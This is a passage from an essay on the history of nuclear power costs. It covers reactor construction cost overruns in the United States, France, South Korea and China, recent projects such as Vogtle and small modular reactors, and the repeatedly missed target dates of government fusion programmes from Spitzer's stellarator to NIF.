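Utilities that started building in 1974–75 expected to pay $615 per kilowatt, almost exactly what plants started in 1966–67 had cost. They seem to have learned what the previous generation of plants cost just as the next one was becoming far more expensive. Utilities' estimates also stayed too low during construction. When plants started in 1970–71 were 90% complete, their owners still expected them to cost $1,105 per kilowatt, and the final cost was 27% higher.

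The improvement in the last row is probably not real. The sample includes only five plants from 1976–77 because it excludes any that utilities expected to finish after 1986, which were the slow ones.

Construction accounts for about 70% of the cost of nuclear electricity, so tripling the construction cost raises the total by 140%. Coal plants were also becoming more expensive, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, but reactors had little room for overruns. Multinational Monitor (1986) reports that analysts generally thought a nuclear plant could cost 20% to 40% more to build than a coal plant and still match its lifetime cost. The magazine also quotes Irvin Bupp, who co-wrote *Light Water* and in 1978 blamed the industry's "systematic confusion of expectation with fact".

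### Where the money went

Including interest, plants begun in 1966–67 cost about $700 per kilowatt, while those begun eight years later cost about $3,100. The Energy Information Administration attributed three-quarters of this increase to the additional labour, materials and equipment used per kilowatt. Interest and rising input prices made up the rest. Interest had a fairly small effect because inflation exceeded borrowing rates in five of the years between 1971 and 1981.

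Larger reactors were supposed to cost less per kilowatt. The agency estimated that a plant 25% larger would have cost 12% less per kilowatt if it had taken the same time to build. But it typically took 18% longer, and the longer schedule was associated with a 22% higher cost. The net result was that the larger plant cost about 7% more per kilowatt. The delay itself was not necessarily the cause, since slow projects also had redesigns, repeated work and idle crews.

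Utilities that managed their own construction paid about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager, and their costs fell as they gained experience. The agency found no such improvement among outside contractors.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports a learning rate of −115% across 107 American reactors, which means the cost of a new plant rose by 115% each time the country's nuclear capacity doubled. Official guidelines and forecasts usually assume that costs fall, at a learning rate between 1% and 10%. To check whether the average hid designs that became cheaper with repetition, the team separately examined the four standard reactor designs with more than 8 GW of capacity each. All four became more expensive, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

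The team then compared itemized costs for one Westinghouse design in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs caused 72% of the increase. These cover engineering offices, site supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, but not the plant's physical parts or the labour to install them. The reactor model was the same in both years, but designing, checking and supervising the plant around it took far more work in 1987.

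Workers also got less done. Between 1976 and 1987 the amount of steel installed per hour of labour fell by 40%, and the amount of concrete by half. Productivity fell in American construction generally, but five to six times faster at nuclear sites. Interviews with craft workers suggest they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they were waiting for tools or materials, or because crews from different trades needed the same space.

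To estimate the effect of safety rules, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attributed about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 directly to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on the site. Regulation as a whole probably accounts for more, because the team counted some of the slowdown from stricter quality-assurance rules, as well as design changes made partly for safety, under "research and development". The containment building is only 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant, so the split between causes may be different in the rest of the plant.

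### France: one buyer, one supplier, rising costs

In France, unlike in the United States, one state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), bought all the reactors and one company, Framatome, built them, at first under licence from Westinghouse. After the oil shock of 1973 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a plan to order 13 GW within two years. France eventually built 58 pressurized-water reactors and connected about 50 GW to the grid in the 1980s alone.

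Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, calls this the most successful expansion of nuclear power in any industrial country. Its construction times still doubled:

| Series | Size (MW) | Reactors | Built between | Average months to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 | 6 | 1971–1979 | 63 |
| CP1 | 900 | 18 | 1974–1985 | 65 |
| CP2 | 900 | 10 | 1976–1987 | 67 |
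| P4 | 1,300 | 8 | 1977–1986 | 78 |
| P'4 | 1,300 | 12 | 1979–1993 | 90 |
| N4 | 1,500 | 4 | 1984–1999 | 126 |

EDF had not published the cost of individual reactors, so Grubler inferred it. He divided the utility's total construction spending for each year among the reactors then being built, assuming that spending on each one rises to a peak and then falls. He estimated that the N4 reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first ones, after adjusting for inflation. Different assumptions gave ratios between 3 and 4.2. He published the result in 2010 in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, which called the rise in costs "negative learning".

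In 2012 the French state auditor, the Cour des comptes, released cost figures for pairs of reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used these figures in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2012) to calculate that costs had risen by an average of 3.76% a year, compared with 8.97% on Grubler's estimates. Grubler's estimates were about right for the early reactors but too high for the late ones. In the audited figures, the most expensive pair cost about €1,630 per kilowatt in 2010 money, about twice as much as the cheapest, which cost about €820.

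In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) dispute the correction, objecting that the auditor left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. The omission affects the level of French costs more than the trend. Spread evenly over the fleet, €10 billion would add about €160 per kilowatt to every reactor's cost, slightly reducing the ratio of the last reactor's cost to the first's. The cost increase would be steeper only if most of the money went on the later plants.

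Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that costs fell as EDF repeated the same type of reactor, and rose when it moved to a new one. Their evidence is thin. They had only 29 pairs of reactors, and size, experience and construction time had all increased together. An ordinary regression could not separate these effects, so they used a less direct statistical method. But the pattern agrees with the construction times, which barely changed across 34 reactors of 900 MW and then jumped with each new design.

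### The seven-country study, South Korea and China

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus argued in 2016 that researchers had concentrated too much on America and France. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. Their summary, the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, treats the United States as an outlier. Costs rose more gently in several other countries, and in South Korea they fell by half between the first reactor, begun in the early 1970s, and the latest. Lovering and her colleagues concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive.

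Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear power, writes in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that people rarely get worse at a task by repeating it. This is a good objection to the phrase "negative learning", but American builders seldom repeated a task. Each new plant tended to be larger than the last, with a different layout, workforce and set of rules.

Two groups of critics replied. Koomey and colleagues pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs clearly fell after 1970. The South Korean figures came from the national nuclear utility and were not independently audited. The high costs of the small demonstration plants of the 1950s also make the early trend look better, but they thought those plants had little to do with later reactors.

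The other reply, *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, objected that overnight cost leaves out the cost of delay. By Lovering's own figures, interest made up an average of 46% of the upfront cost of an American reactor. More than 97% of the 180 reactors in Gilbert and colleagues' data went over budget, with a median overrun of 65%. The average overrun was 117%, compared with 71% for hydroelectric dams, 13% for coal, gas and similar plants, 8% for wind farms and 1% for solar plants.

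They also noticed that the seven-country study's count of South Korean reactors varied between 24 and 28 from page to page. Some of the reactors may have been unfinished, in which case the utility would have supplied estimates instead of final costs.

| Country | Who built | Time to build | Overnight cost | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Dozens of utilities, many contractors | 91 months, rising to 132 | Rose 3.8-fold between plants begun in 1966–67 and 1974–75 | Good: utilities' reports to the government |
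| France | One utility, one reactor supplier | 63 months, rising to 126 | Rose two- to 3.5-fold | Fair: audited, but with disputed omissions |
| South Korea | One utility group | Below the world median since 1990 | Fell by about half | Weak: the utility's own figures |
| China | A few state companies | Below the world median since 1990 | No audited series | Weak |

South Korea's national power company signed a contract in 2009 to build four 1,400 MW reactors at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates. Each took eight to nine years to build, which was slower than promised but much faster than recent projects in Europe and the United States. In 2012 and 2013, investigators found that suppliers to South Korea's domestic reactors had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts, and several reactors had to shut down while the operator replaced the parts.

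China is the only country now building reactors at anything like the French pace. It had three in 2000 and nearly 60 by 2025, and its government has approved about ten more each year since 2022. Reactors still supply less than 5% of its electricity because demand has grown so quickly.

### Testing the explanations

**Safety regulation** certainly raised costs, but the rise began before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Plants begun in 1968–69 took an average of 107 months to build, so most were finished before the accident. They cost 70% more per kilowatt than plants begun in 1966–67, and nearly three times their original estimates. Costs rose much more after the accident. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* reports that, for reactors under construction at the time, build times reached 13 to 17 years and costs reached nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

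Even then, regulation did not affect every plant the same way. Workers were building St. Lucie 2 in Florida under the same federal regulator when the accident happened, and they finished it in six years for $3,100 per kilowatt. The wait for a construction permit does not explain the delays either. By 1974 the AEC had reduced it to 19 months, yet plants begun that year took 11 years to build. Rules that changed during construction did more damage because they forced builders to redo finished work. Costs also rose in France, where the regulator was far less intrusive, though EDF did add safety features to each new series.

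**Design changes** are the explanation that best fits the French evidence. Costs and delays increased when EDF moved to 1,300 MW reactors, again when it replaced American features with French ones in the P'4 series, and most of all with the wholly French N4. Grubler attributes the N4 partly to institutional pride, since France's atomic energy commission wanted to recover its role as a reactor developer.

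Even standard designs became more expensive in America, but only the reactor was standard. Utilities ordered different buildings, cooling systems and layouts around it, and hired different contractors to build them. EDF repeated most of the plant, with largely the same organization. The American and French records are consistent if the savings come from repeating the whole project with the same people.

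**Falling site productivity** accounted for a large part of the American increase. It was partly a result of the other problems, since late drawings, missing materials and repeated inspections leave crews idle. Contracts may have made it worse. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque cite research suggesting that outside contractors did not become cheaper because they worked on cost-plus terms, under which the utility reimbursed whatever they spent.

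Interest rates explain why some late plants nearly bankrupted their owners, particularly after real rates rose in 1981, but not why a plant needed several times as much labour and material.

**Weak demand** explains the halt in orders better than the rise in costs. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island, and utilities completed none of the reactors they ordered after 1974. French planners also overestimated demand. In 1973 a government commission forecast that electricity use would reach 750 TWh in 2000, but it reached only 430 TWh. EDF kept ordering for several years and ended up with too many reactors, then slowed construction after 1981 so that its suppliers could keep their skilled workers. In both countries low demand probably added to costs by prolonging projects.

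No single cause explains all of these cost changes. Costs rose fastest where many inexperienced buyers started large plants before the designs and rules had settled, and more slowly where one organization built the same plant again and again. South Korea's costs may have fallen under those conditions, but nobody outside its utility has been able to confirm it.

### What cheap French electricity did for France

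If fission could transform an economy, it should have done so in France. Reactors supplied under a tenth of the country's electricity in 1973 and about three-quarters by 1990. Grubler estimates that the whole programme cost about €230 billion in 2008 money, including research, fuel and provision for waste. At a 5% discount rate, this comes to about €31 per MWh of electricity produced.

French customers paid less for electricity than their neighbours. In 2007, before taxes, industrial customers paid about €54 per MWh in France and €95 in Germany, while households paid about €92 in France and €143 in Germany. A saving of €45 per MWh on 430 TWh a year would total about €19 billion, or 1% of French national income. This is a generous estimate of what reactors saved, because German prices included the cost of renewable energy subsidies and carbon permits, and the French government held its tariffs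 down.

France also reduced its dependence on oil, which had been the main purpose of the Messmer plan. Oil generated about 40% of its electricity in 1973 and about 2% in 1990. Over the same period its total oil consumption fell by 30%, from about 127 million tonnes a year to 89 million. Power stations accounted for roughly 17 million tonnes of that fall, a little under half. Britain, which relied much more on coal, cut its oil use by about a quarter, so much of the French reduction would probably have happened without reactors.

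None of this is visible in economic growth. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that between 1973 and 1998 income per head grew by 1.6% a year in both France and Germany, 1.8% in Britain and 2.1% in Italy. Italy voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and closed its last reactors in 1990.

The comparison rules out a transformation of the French economy, but not a smaller benefit from the reactors. An extra percentage point of growth every year would have made France more than a quarter richer by 1998, which would be easy to see. A gain of 1% of income over 25 years adds only about 0.04 percentage points to yearly growth, and the differences between these countries are several times larger, for reasons such as German reunification. No one knows how France would have done without its reactors. The savings would have been much greater if oil had stayed as expensive as it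 was in 1980, but the price collapsed in 1986, when France had already paid for most of the plants.

France also provides evidence about new uses of electricity, which the cost-share calculation leaves out. EDF promoted electric heating, which spread to roughly a third of French homes, and a large aluminium smelter opened in 1991 at Dunkirk, close to the Gravelines nuclear plant. France became Europe's largest exporter of electricity in most years. These were useful ways to sell surplus power, but none created a new kind of industry, as coal had done with the railways. Cleaner air was a larger benefit, but national income does not measure it directly.

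Relying on one type of plant also carried a risk. In 2022 inspectors found corrosion in the pipes of several reactors, and EDF had to shut down many of them for checks and repairs. French nuclear output fell to 279 TWh, the lowest in more than 30 years. France imported more electricity than it exported that year, during a European gas crisis.

Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17.5% in 1996 and had fallen to about 9% by 2024. Reactors produced nearly the same amount of electricity in 2024 as in 2006, while total generation grew by more than half.

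### The revival of the 2000s

High gas prices and concern about climate change renewed interest in reactors after 2000. In 2005 Congress offered loan guarantees and tax credits for new plants, and by early 2009 American companies had announced plans for about 30 reactors. In 2008 the IAEA projected that the world would have between 473 and 748 GW of nuclear capacity in 2030, up from 372 GW at the end of 2007.

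The cost estimates behind these plans were low by historical standards. In *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, Koomey and Hultman (2007) calculated what electricity had cost at 99 American reactors. They proposed that a forecast needs more justification the further it lies from the historical median. Several industry projections of construction cost and time were far below the median and came with little justification.

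The estimates soon rose. An influential MIT study in 2003 had assumed an overnight cost of $2,000 per kilowatt. Du and Parsons's 2009 *Update on the Cost of Nuclear Power* doubled that to about $4,000, partly because steel and other commodities had become more expensive. In 2008, Progress Energy told Florida regulators that two planned reactors would cost $14 billion, triple its estimate of little more than a year earlier, Grist reported. That was over $6,400 per kilowatt. *High Cost of Nuclear Power*, by Maryland PIRG, a campaign group opposed to new reactors, also found that estimates had more than tripled since 2005.

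The case for building reactors then disappeared because shale drilling made gas cheap, electricity demand stopped growing after the 2008 recession, and the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan turned several governments against nuclear power. Progress Energy's successor cancelled the Florida plant. American utilities started building four of the 30 or so proposed reactors.

World capacity at the end of 2024 was 377 GW, 5 GW more than in 2007. The IAEA no longer counts suspended reactors, most of which are in Japan, but including them would raise the total by about 5%. The world would have to add 16 GW a year for six years to reach even the low end of the 2008 range by 2030.

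### Vogtle, Flamanville and their Chinese twins

Two of the four American reactors were at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. Their owners abandoned them in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The other two, at Vogtle in Georgia, entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late. Their owners had expected to pay $14 billion but paid about $35 billion, or $15,700 per kilowatt including interest. If the owners must earn 10% of that cost each year and the reactors run at a capacity factor of 90%, capital alone costs about $199 per MWh. At the price they had expected, it would have cost $79.

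Vogtle uses the Westinghouse AP1000, which was meant to be simple and quick to build. Natural air circulation can cool its containment in an emergency without pumps, but this requires a gap between the steel shell and the surrounding concrete. Eash-Gates and colleagues calculate that the steel had to be five times as thick as in the older design. Factory-made modules were supposed to save labour on site, but workers at Vogtle and V.C. Summer installed steel three to four times more slowly than assumed in industry guidelines, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly.

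Europe's new design, the EPR, did no better. In Finland, the French supplier Areva agreed in 2003 to build Olkiluoto 3 for a fixed price of about €3 billion, much as General Electric had done at Oyster Creek. The reactor began regular operation in 2023, 18 years after construction started, and cost around €11 billion. The losses helped ruin Areva, which the French government had to rescue. EDF's EPR at Flamanville first supplied the grid in December 2024, 12 years late. Its construction cost had risen from €3.3 billion to €13.2 billion in 2015 money.

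China built both designs and finished sooner. It started two EPRs at Taishan and its first AP1000s at Sanmen in 2009 and 2010, and all of them were running by 2019. They were still several years late, which suggests that the designs were difficult to build. But Flamanville took 17 years and Taishan 1 took nine, even though both are EPRs and EDF was involved in both projects. China's experienced workforce and established suppliers probably account for much of the difference.

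Britain is now trying to lower costs by repeating a design. EDF's two EPRs at Hinkley Point were to cost £18 billion. In 2024 the company raised its estimate to between £31 billion and £34 billion in 2015 prices, with the first reactor starting between 2029 and 2031. In July 2025 the British government approved a near copy at Sizewell for £38 billion in 2024 prices. Adjusted for inflation, this is less than Hinkley's latest estimate, but still about £12,000 per kilowatt.

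### The revival of the 2020s

Forecasts have risen again. At the United Nations climate conference in December 2023, more than 20 countries pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. The IAEA has raised its projections repeatedly:

| Year of projection | Capacity at the time (GW) | Projected for | Low case (GW) | High case (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 372 | 2030 | 473 | 748 |
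| 2020 | 392 | 2050 | 363 | 715 |
| 2025 | 377 | 2050 | 561 | 992 |

Between 2020 and 2025 the low case rose by more than half, although capacity did not grow. As in the 1960s, forecasters were responding to plans and policies, with little new evidence about costs. The high case requires a net increase of about 24 GW a year for 26 years. The world added about 18 GW a year in the 1980s, the industry's best decade. The low case requires 7 GW a year, most of which China could supply at its present pace.

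In May 2025 President Trump set more ambitious goals for the United States: 400 GW of nuclear capacity by 2050, up from about 97 GW, and ten large reactors under construction by 2030. Reaching 400 GW means adding about 12 GW a year for 25 years, three times what the country managed in the late 1970s, when the industry was experienced and had a full order book.

In October 2025 the government and Westinghouse's owners announced a partnership to build at least $80 billion worth of Westinghouse reactors. At Vogtle's cost per kilowatt, $80 billion would buy between four and five reactors. The next AP1000s should be cheaper than Vogtle because the design is now complete and some of the workforce has experience, but there is no American precedent for a cost reduction as large as the plan needs.

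The quickest way to add nuclear capacity is to use existing plants. Owners are working to reopen Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft has agreed to buy the Three Mile Island reactor's output for 20 years to supply its data centres, and Google has a similar agreement for Duane Arnold. Together the three plants would restore a little over 2 GW.

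Developers of small reactors, which generate up to about 300 MW each, hope to avoid the cost problems of large ones by making most of the parts in factories, where costs tend to fall with repetition. The first American project to get a firm price was a 462 MW plant that NuScale planned in Idaho for a group of western towns and small utilities. By 2023 its estimated cost had risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, about $20,000 per kilowatt, and the price of its power had risen from $58 to $89 per MWh, even after federal subsidies. Too few towns signed up, and the partners cancelled it that November. The Centre for Independent Studies, an Australian think tank, objects to judging nuclear costs by an unfinished first-of-a-kind project. The objection is reasonable, but the West has no finished commercial small reactors to use instead.

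Ontario will provide a better test. In May 2025 it approved four 300 MW reactors at Darlington for C$20.9 billion, or about C$17,400 per kilowatt. The first is to cost C$6.1 billion, plus C$1.6 billion for facilities that all four will share. The other three are to cost an average of C$4.4 billion each, 28% less than the first. That would require a learning rate of about 20%, twice the highest rate in the forecasts that Eash-Gates and colleagues collected.

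The Tennessee Valley Authority, whose order did much to start the boom of 1966, applied in May 2025 to build the same small reactor at Clinch River, on the site of the breeder reactor that Congress abandoned in 1983. In Wyoming, TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, has been preparing a site since 2024 for a 345 MW reactor cooled by liquid sodium. It aims to finish the reactor around 2030.

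## 1951–2026: Government fusion programmes and their target dates

Governments paid for nearly all fusion research until the 2010s, and most of the target dates they and their scientists set passed without the promised result. The experiments did improve, however. *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* (2021) tracks the highest value achieved for plasma pressure multiplied by confinement time, which rose more than a million-fold, from 3 millionths of a bar-second in 1960 to 4 bar-seconds in 1997. The ideal ignition condition given earlier is equivalent to about 9 bar-seconds.

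| Promise made | By | What was promised | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Lyman Spitzer, Princeton | A series of machines ending in a power plant | About 1961 | Stopped one machine short of the plant |
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha, India | A method of releasing fusion energy under control | 1975 | More energy out than reached the target, 2022 |
| 1958 | John Cockcroft, Britain | Fusion power | About 1978 | None by 2026 |
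| 1976 | US energy research agency | Demonstration plant, on the reference budget | 1998 | Not built |
| 1980 | US Congress | Demonstration plant | About 2000 | Not built |
| 2006 | ITER's seven partners | First plasma | 2016 | Now due in 2034 |
| 2009 | A physicist at the National Ignition Facility | Ignition | Within the year | 2022 |

### Spitzer's four machines

In March 1951 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, announced that a scientist working for him had achieved controlled fusion. The claim was false, but it led Lyman Spitzer, a Princeton astrophysicist, to think about how it might be done. He described his ideas to the AEC on 11 May and sent in a written proposal on 23 July, according to OSTI, the Department of Energy's technical information office. The AEC gave him $50,000 to begin (Energy Encyclopedia, *Stellarator Concept*). Spitzer, a serious mountaineer, suggested the name Project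 Matterhorn because the work looked as hard as climbing a mountain (Hammett, 2024).

Charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines, so a straight magnetic tube can hold a plasma everywhere except at its ends. Bending the tube into a ring removes the ends but makes the field stronger on the inside of the bend, which makes particles drift to the wall. Spitzer's stellarator twisted the ring into a figure of eight so that the drift in one half would roughly cancel the drift in the other.

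He planned four steps. Model A would show that the shape could hold a plasma, Model B would heat it, Model C would be a large prototype, and Model D would be a power plant. He expected this to take about ten years. In 1954 his team designed a Model D that would have generated around 5,000 MW, more than 80 times as much as Shippingport. At that point no one had heated a plasma to anything like fusion temperature.

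Model A, a tabletop glass tube, ran in early 1953 and worked as Spitzer had hoped. Model B did not, and the team built several versions of it; *Highlights in Early Stellarator Research at Princeton* (Stix, 1998) describes five. One difficulty was that the team heated the plasma by driving an electric current through it. If such a current bends slightly, its magnetic field becomes stronger on the inside of the bend and pushes the current further out, so the plasma kinks and hits the wall. Martin Kruskal, a colleague of Spitzer's, calculated the largest current that would avoid this, and it was too small to heat the plasma to fusion temperatures.

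The plasma also leaked. Theory said that the loss should fall with the square of the magnetic field, but the measured loss was close to a much worse rule that the physicist David Bohm had proposed in the 1940s. On Bohm's rule, the rate at which plasma spreads across the field is

*D* = *T*/(16*B*)

with *D* in square metres per second, the temperature *T* in electronvolts and the field *B* in teslas. A tube of plasma with radius *a* then lasts about *a*²/(5.8*D*) seconds. For a reactor at 10,000 electronvolts and 5 teslas, *D* is 125, and a plasma two metres in radius would last for about 5 milliseconds. A tokamak plasma of ordinary density needs about two seconds. To get that under Bohm's rule, the tube would have to be 76 metres across.

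Princeton built Model C anyway, made it much larger than the earlier machines, and ran it through most of the 1960s. Its plasma also leaked at nearly Bohm's rate, and Princeton never built Model D.

### Bhabha's twenty years and the ZETA neutrons

The best-known early forecast came from Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic programme. He opened the United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in August 1955 and predicted there that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" within two decades. He thought this would solve the world's energy problems permanently, because the oceans contained the fuel.

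How wrong he was depends on what he meant by a method. Physicists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, probably produced genuine thermonuclear reactions in a laboratory plasma in 1958, in minute quantities. His forecast was 47 years out if he meant a method that released more energy than the experimenters delivered, and it remains unfulfilled if he meant a solution to the energy problem.

Within three years, British results seemed to prove him right. ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at the Harwell laboratory, squeezed deuterium gas with a current of up to 200,000 amperes. From August 1957 it gave off as many as a million neutrons a pulse. A hot enough plasma should produce neutrons, because fusing two deuterium nuclei releases one about half the time. Light from the gas suggested a temperature of up to 5 million °C. Harwell announced the results in January 1958. Cockcroft, its director, told reporters he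 was 90% certain that the neutrons were thermonuclear, and talked of fusion power in about 20 years.

In a thermonuclear plasma the nuclei move at random, and their collisions send out neutrons with the same average energy in every direction. An electric field can also produce neutrons by driving a few nuclei along the ring into the others. Neutrons leaving in the direction of this beam then have more energy than those leaving the opposite way. Basil Rose, a Harwell physicist, measured the energies with a cloud chamber and found this difference, which reversed when the operators reversed the current. Most of the neutrons therefore came from a beam, and raising the current further would not lead to a power plant. The light from the gas was also misleading, because turbulence can spread out spectral lines in the same way as heat. Harwell withdrew the claim in May 1958.

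Even genuine fusion on that scale would have been a weak basis for a forecast. A million neutrons implies about two million reactions, which release roughly a millionth of a joule in total, while ZETA's capacitors stored half a million joules. Forecasters remained confident after the retraction. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021) cites a 1960 report that expected Europe to have about 250 fusion power plants within 20 years.

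### The tokamak

Soviet physicists overcame the limit set by Bohm's rule with the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine with a strong magnetic field running around the ring and a moderate current through the plasma. The current gives the field the twist that Spitzer had got from the figure of eight, and the strong field lets the plasma carry more current before it kinks. In August 1968 Lev Artsimovich reported that his team's T-3 machine in Moscow had heated electrons to around 10 million °C and held the plasma more than ten times as long as Bohm's rule allowed.

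After ZETA, many Western physicists distrusted indirect temperature measurements like Artsimovich's. He invited a British team that had developed a better method, partly on ZETA. They took several tonnes of equipment to Moscow in 1969 and fired a laser through the plasma. Electrons scatter the light and shift its colour according to their speed, so the spread of colours gives the temperature directly. The British readings confirmed the Soviet ones. Princeton turned Model C into a tokamak within months, and most of the world's magnetic fusion funding then went to tokamaks.

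By then the field had spent its first 18 years finding a device that could hold a plasma reasonably well, a problem fission never had.

### The 1976 plan and the 1980 Act

The 1973 oil crisis gave American fusion researchers money and a reason to name a target date. In July 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which had taken over the AEC's research, published the most careful timetable any government had yet produced. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* offered five paths, called Logics, and left the choice to the White House and Congress.

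| Path | Funding | Demonstration plant | Total cost to that date (billions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Level research budget | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II | Moderate growth, one project after another | 2005 | 16.2 |
| III (reference) | Ample but limited | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV | Money a secondary constraint | 1993 | 14.8 |
| V | Every reasonable request met at once | 1990 | 20.1 |

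The slow path cost more in total than the reference path because the laboratories would have had to pay their staff for seven more years. (Prices have risen about fivefold since 1978, so $15.5 billion then is nearly $80 billion now.)

On the reference path, Princeton's Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) would start in 1981, followed by a machine to test ignition in 1985, an experimental reactor making net electricity in 1991 and a demonstration plant in 1998. A second line of machines would be magnetic mirrors, which are straight tubes with stronger magnetic fields at the ends, and a third would be fast-pulsed devices.

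The projected dates depended on experimental results as well as funding. On the reference budget, the planners' date for a tokamak demonstration ranged from 1995 to 2005, depending on whether experiments went better or worse than expected. If a review due in 1979 found both the physics and the engineering "poor", they gave no date and wrote that they would reassess in 1982. People who now cite the plan as showing how much money would have delivered fusion by a given date tend to omit that case.

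Congress adopted the ambition in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of October 1980. The Act called for an engineering test device by 1990 and a demonstration plant at about the turn of the century, and envisaged doubling the budget within seven years. It did not provide the money, which Congress has to vote separately each year. The Reagan administration thought demonstration plants were industry's responsibility. Edwin Kintner, who had directed the programme since the 1976 plan, resigned in late 1981 over the refusal to go ahead with the engineering device.

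By 1986 the department's plan no longer explicitly included a prototype demonstration. Its own advisory board noted the omission and thought a demonstration would probably be necessary (ERAB 1986). Another panel warned that without new money for the next machines, fusion would remain "only a research effort" (FPAC 1990). In the early 1990s the official target was a demonstration in about 2025.

GAO had warned in a 1979 report that the fusion programme might bring disappointments. Its auditors attributed the growth in fusion budgets partly to a general belief that fusion would help solve the nation's energy problems, and found that officials' optimistic public statements had reinforced that belief. A programme that raises money by promising dates is vulnerable when the dates slip, and after oil prices collapsed in 1986 there was little urgency to protect it.

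### What the machines achieved

TFTR produced its first plasma in December 1982, about 18 months late, but did not run on an equal mix of deuterium and tritium until December 1993. Its European rival, the Joint European Torus (JET) in England, started in 1983 and closed at the end of 2023. The table compares their best results with those of the National Ignition Facility (NIF), Livermore's laser.

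| Experiment | Fusion output | Delivered to the plasma or target | Gain | Electricity used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFTR, 1994 | 10.7 MW | About 40 MW | 0.27 | Hundreds of MW |
| JET, 1997 | 16 MW at peak | About 25 MW | 0.63 | Hundreds of MW |
| JET, 2023 | 69.3 MJ over 6 seconds | About 210 MJ | 0.33 | About 3,000 MJ |
| NIF, December 2022 | 3.15 MJ | 2.05 MJ | 1.5 | About 300 MJ |
| NIF, July 2023 | 3.9 MJ | 2.05 MJ | 1.9 | About 300 MJ |
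| NIF, February 2024 | 5.2 MJ | 2.2 MJ | 2.4 | About 300 MJ |
| NIF, April 2025 | 8.6 MJ | 2.08 MJ | 4.13 | 300–400 MJ |

JET's 1997 record is a brief peak, while its 2023 record is for the most energy from a single pulse, at a lower gain. No magnetic machine has beaten the 1997 gain in nearly three decades, as Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026) point out in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*.

In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), John Holdren, a plasma physicist who was President Obama's science adviser, compares the electricity JET used with the electricity its fusion power could have generated. In its last record run, JET averaged 11.6 MW of fusion power, from which he thinks a plant might make 7 MW of electricity. JET was drawing about 500 MW, so it fell short of engineering breakeven by a factor of about 70.

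That somewhat understates how well tokamaks perform. A plant would also recover the 35 MW of heat that JET's operators put into the plasma. At 40% efficiency, this and the fusion heat would give about 19 MW of electricity, reducing the shortfall to a factor of 27. Much of the 500 MW went into copper magnets, whereas a power plant would use superconducting ones, which need power mainly for refrigeration. The gain of 0.33 is the more serious shortfall, since a plant would need a gain of at least 20.

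NIF also missed its target dates. Congress funded it mainly for research on nuclear weapons, and it cost $3.5 billion to build, according to Scientific American's *Why Nuclear Fusion Won’t Solve the Climate Crisis*. When experiments began in 2009, the NIF physicist Siegfried Glenzer predicted ignition within the year, but it took 13 years. The capsule collapsed less evenly than the computer models had predicted, and early shots released only thousands of joules. Livermore was meanwhile designing a power plant called LIFE, and its staff had been asking utility executives what they would want from one, as Nautilus' *Will Fusion Energy Ever Come Together?* (2014) reported. The laboratory dropped LIFE around 2014, more than eight years before NIF achieved the ignition that the plant depended on.

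The December 2022 shot was still a real first demonstration, and NIF has repeated it. Tammy Ma, who leads Livermore's fusion energy institute, says in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* that NIF had ignited its fuel ten times by May 2026. But the laser used about 300 MJ of electricity to produce the 3 MJ result, according to EnergyNow (2023). Converting the 8.6 MJ from the best shot into electricity at 40% efficiency would return about a hundredth of the electricity used. NIF's lasers are an old and inefficient design, and newer ones could perhaps narrow this gap by a factor of ten or more.

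NIF's firing rate is further from what a power plant needs. Holdren puts it at two shots on a good day, while a plant would need about ten a second. If NIF fired two shots a day as good as its best, it would release an average of 200 watts of heat, the same as Fermi's pile at its highest power. Holdren also recalls fuel capsules costing about $10,000 each. At that price, the capsule alone would add about $10,000 to the cost of each kilowatt-hour from the record shot. He thinks a plant could afford only a few cents per capsule.

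### ITER's moving dates

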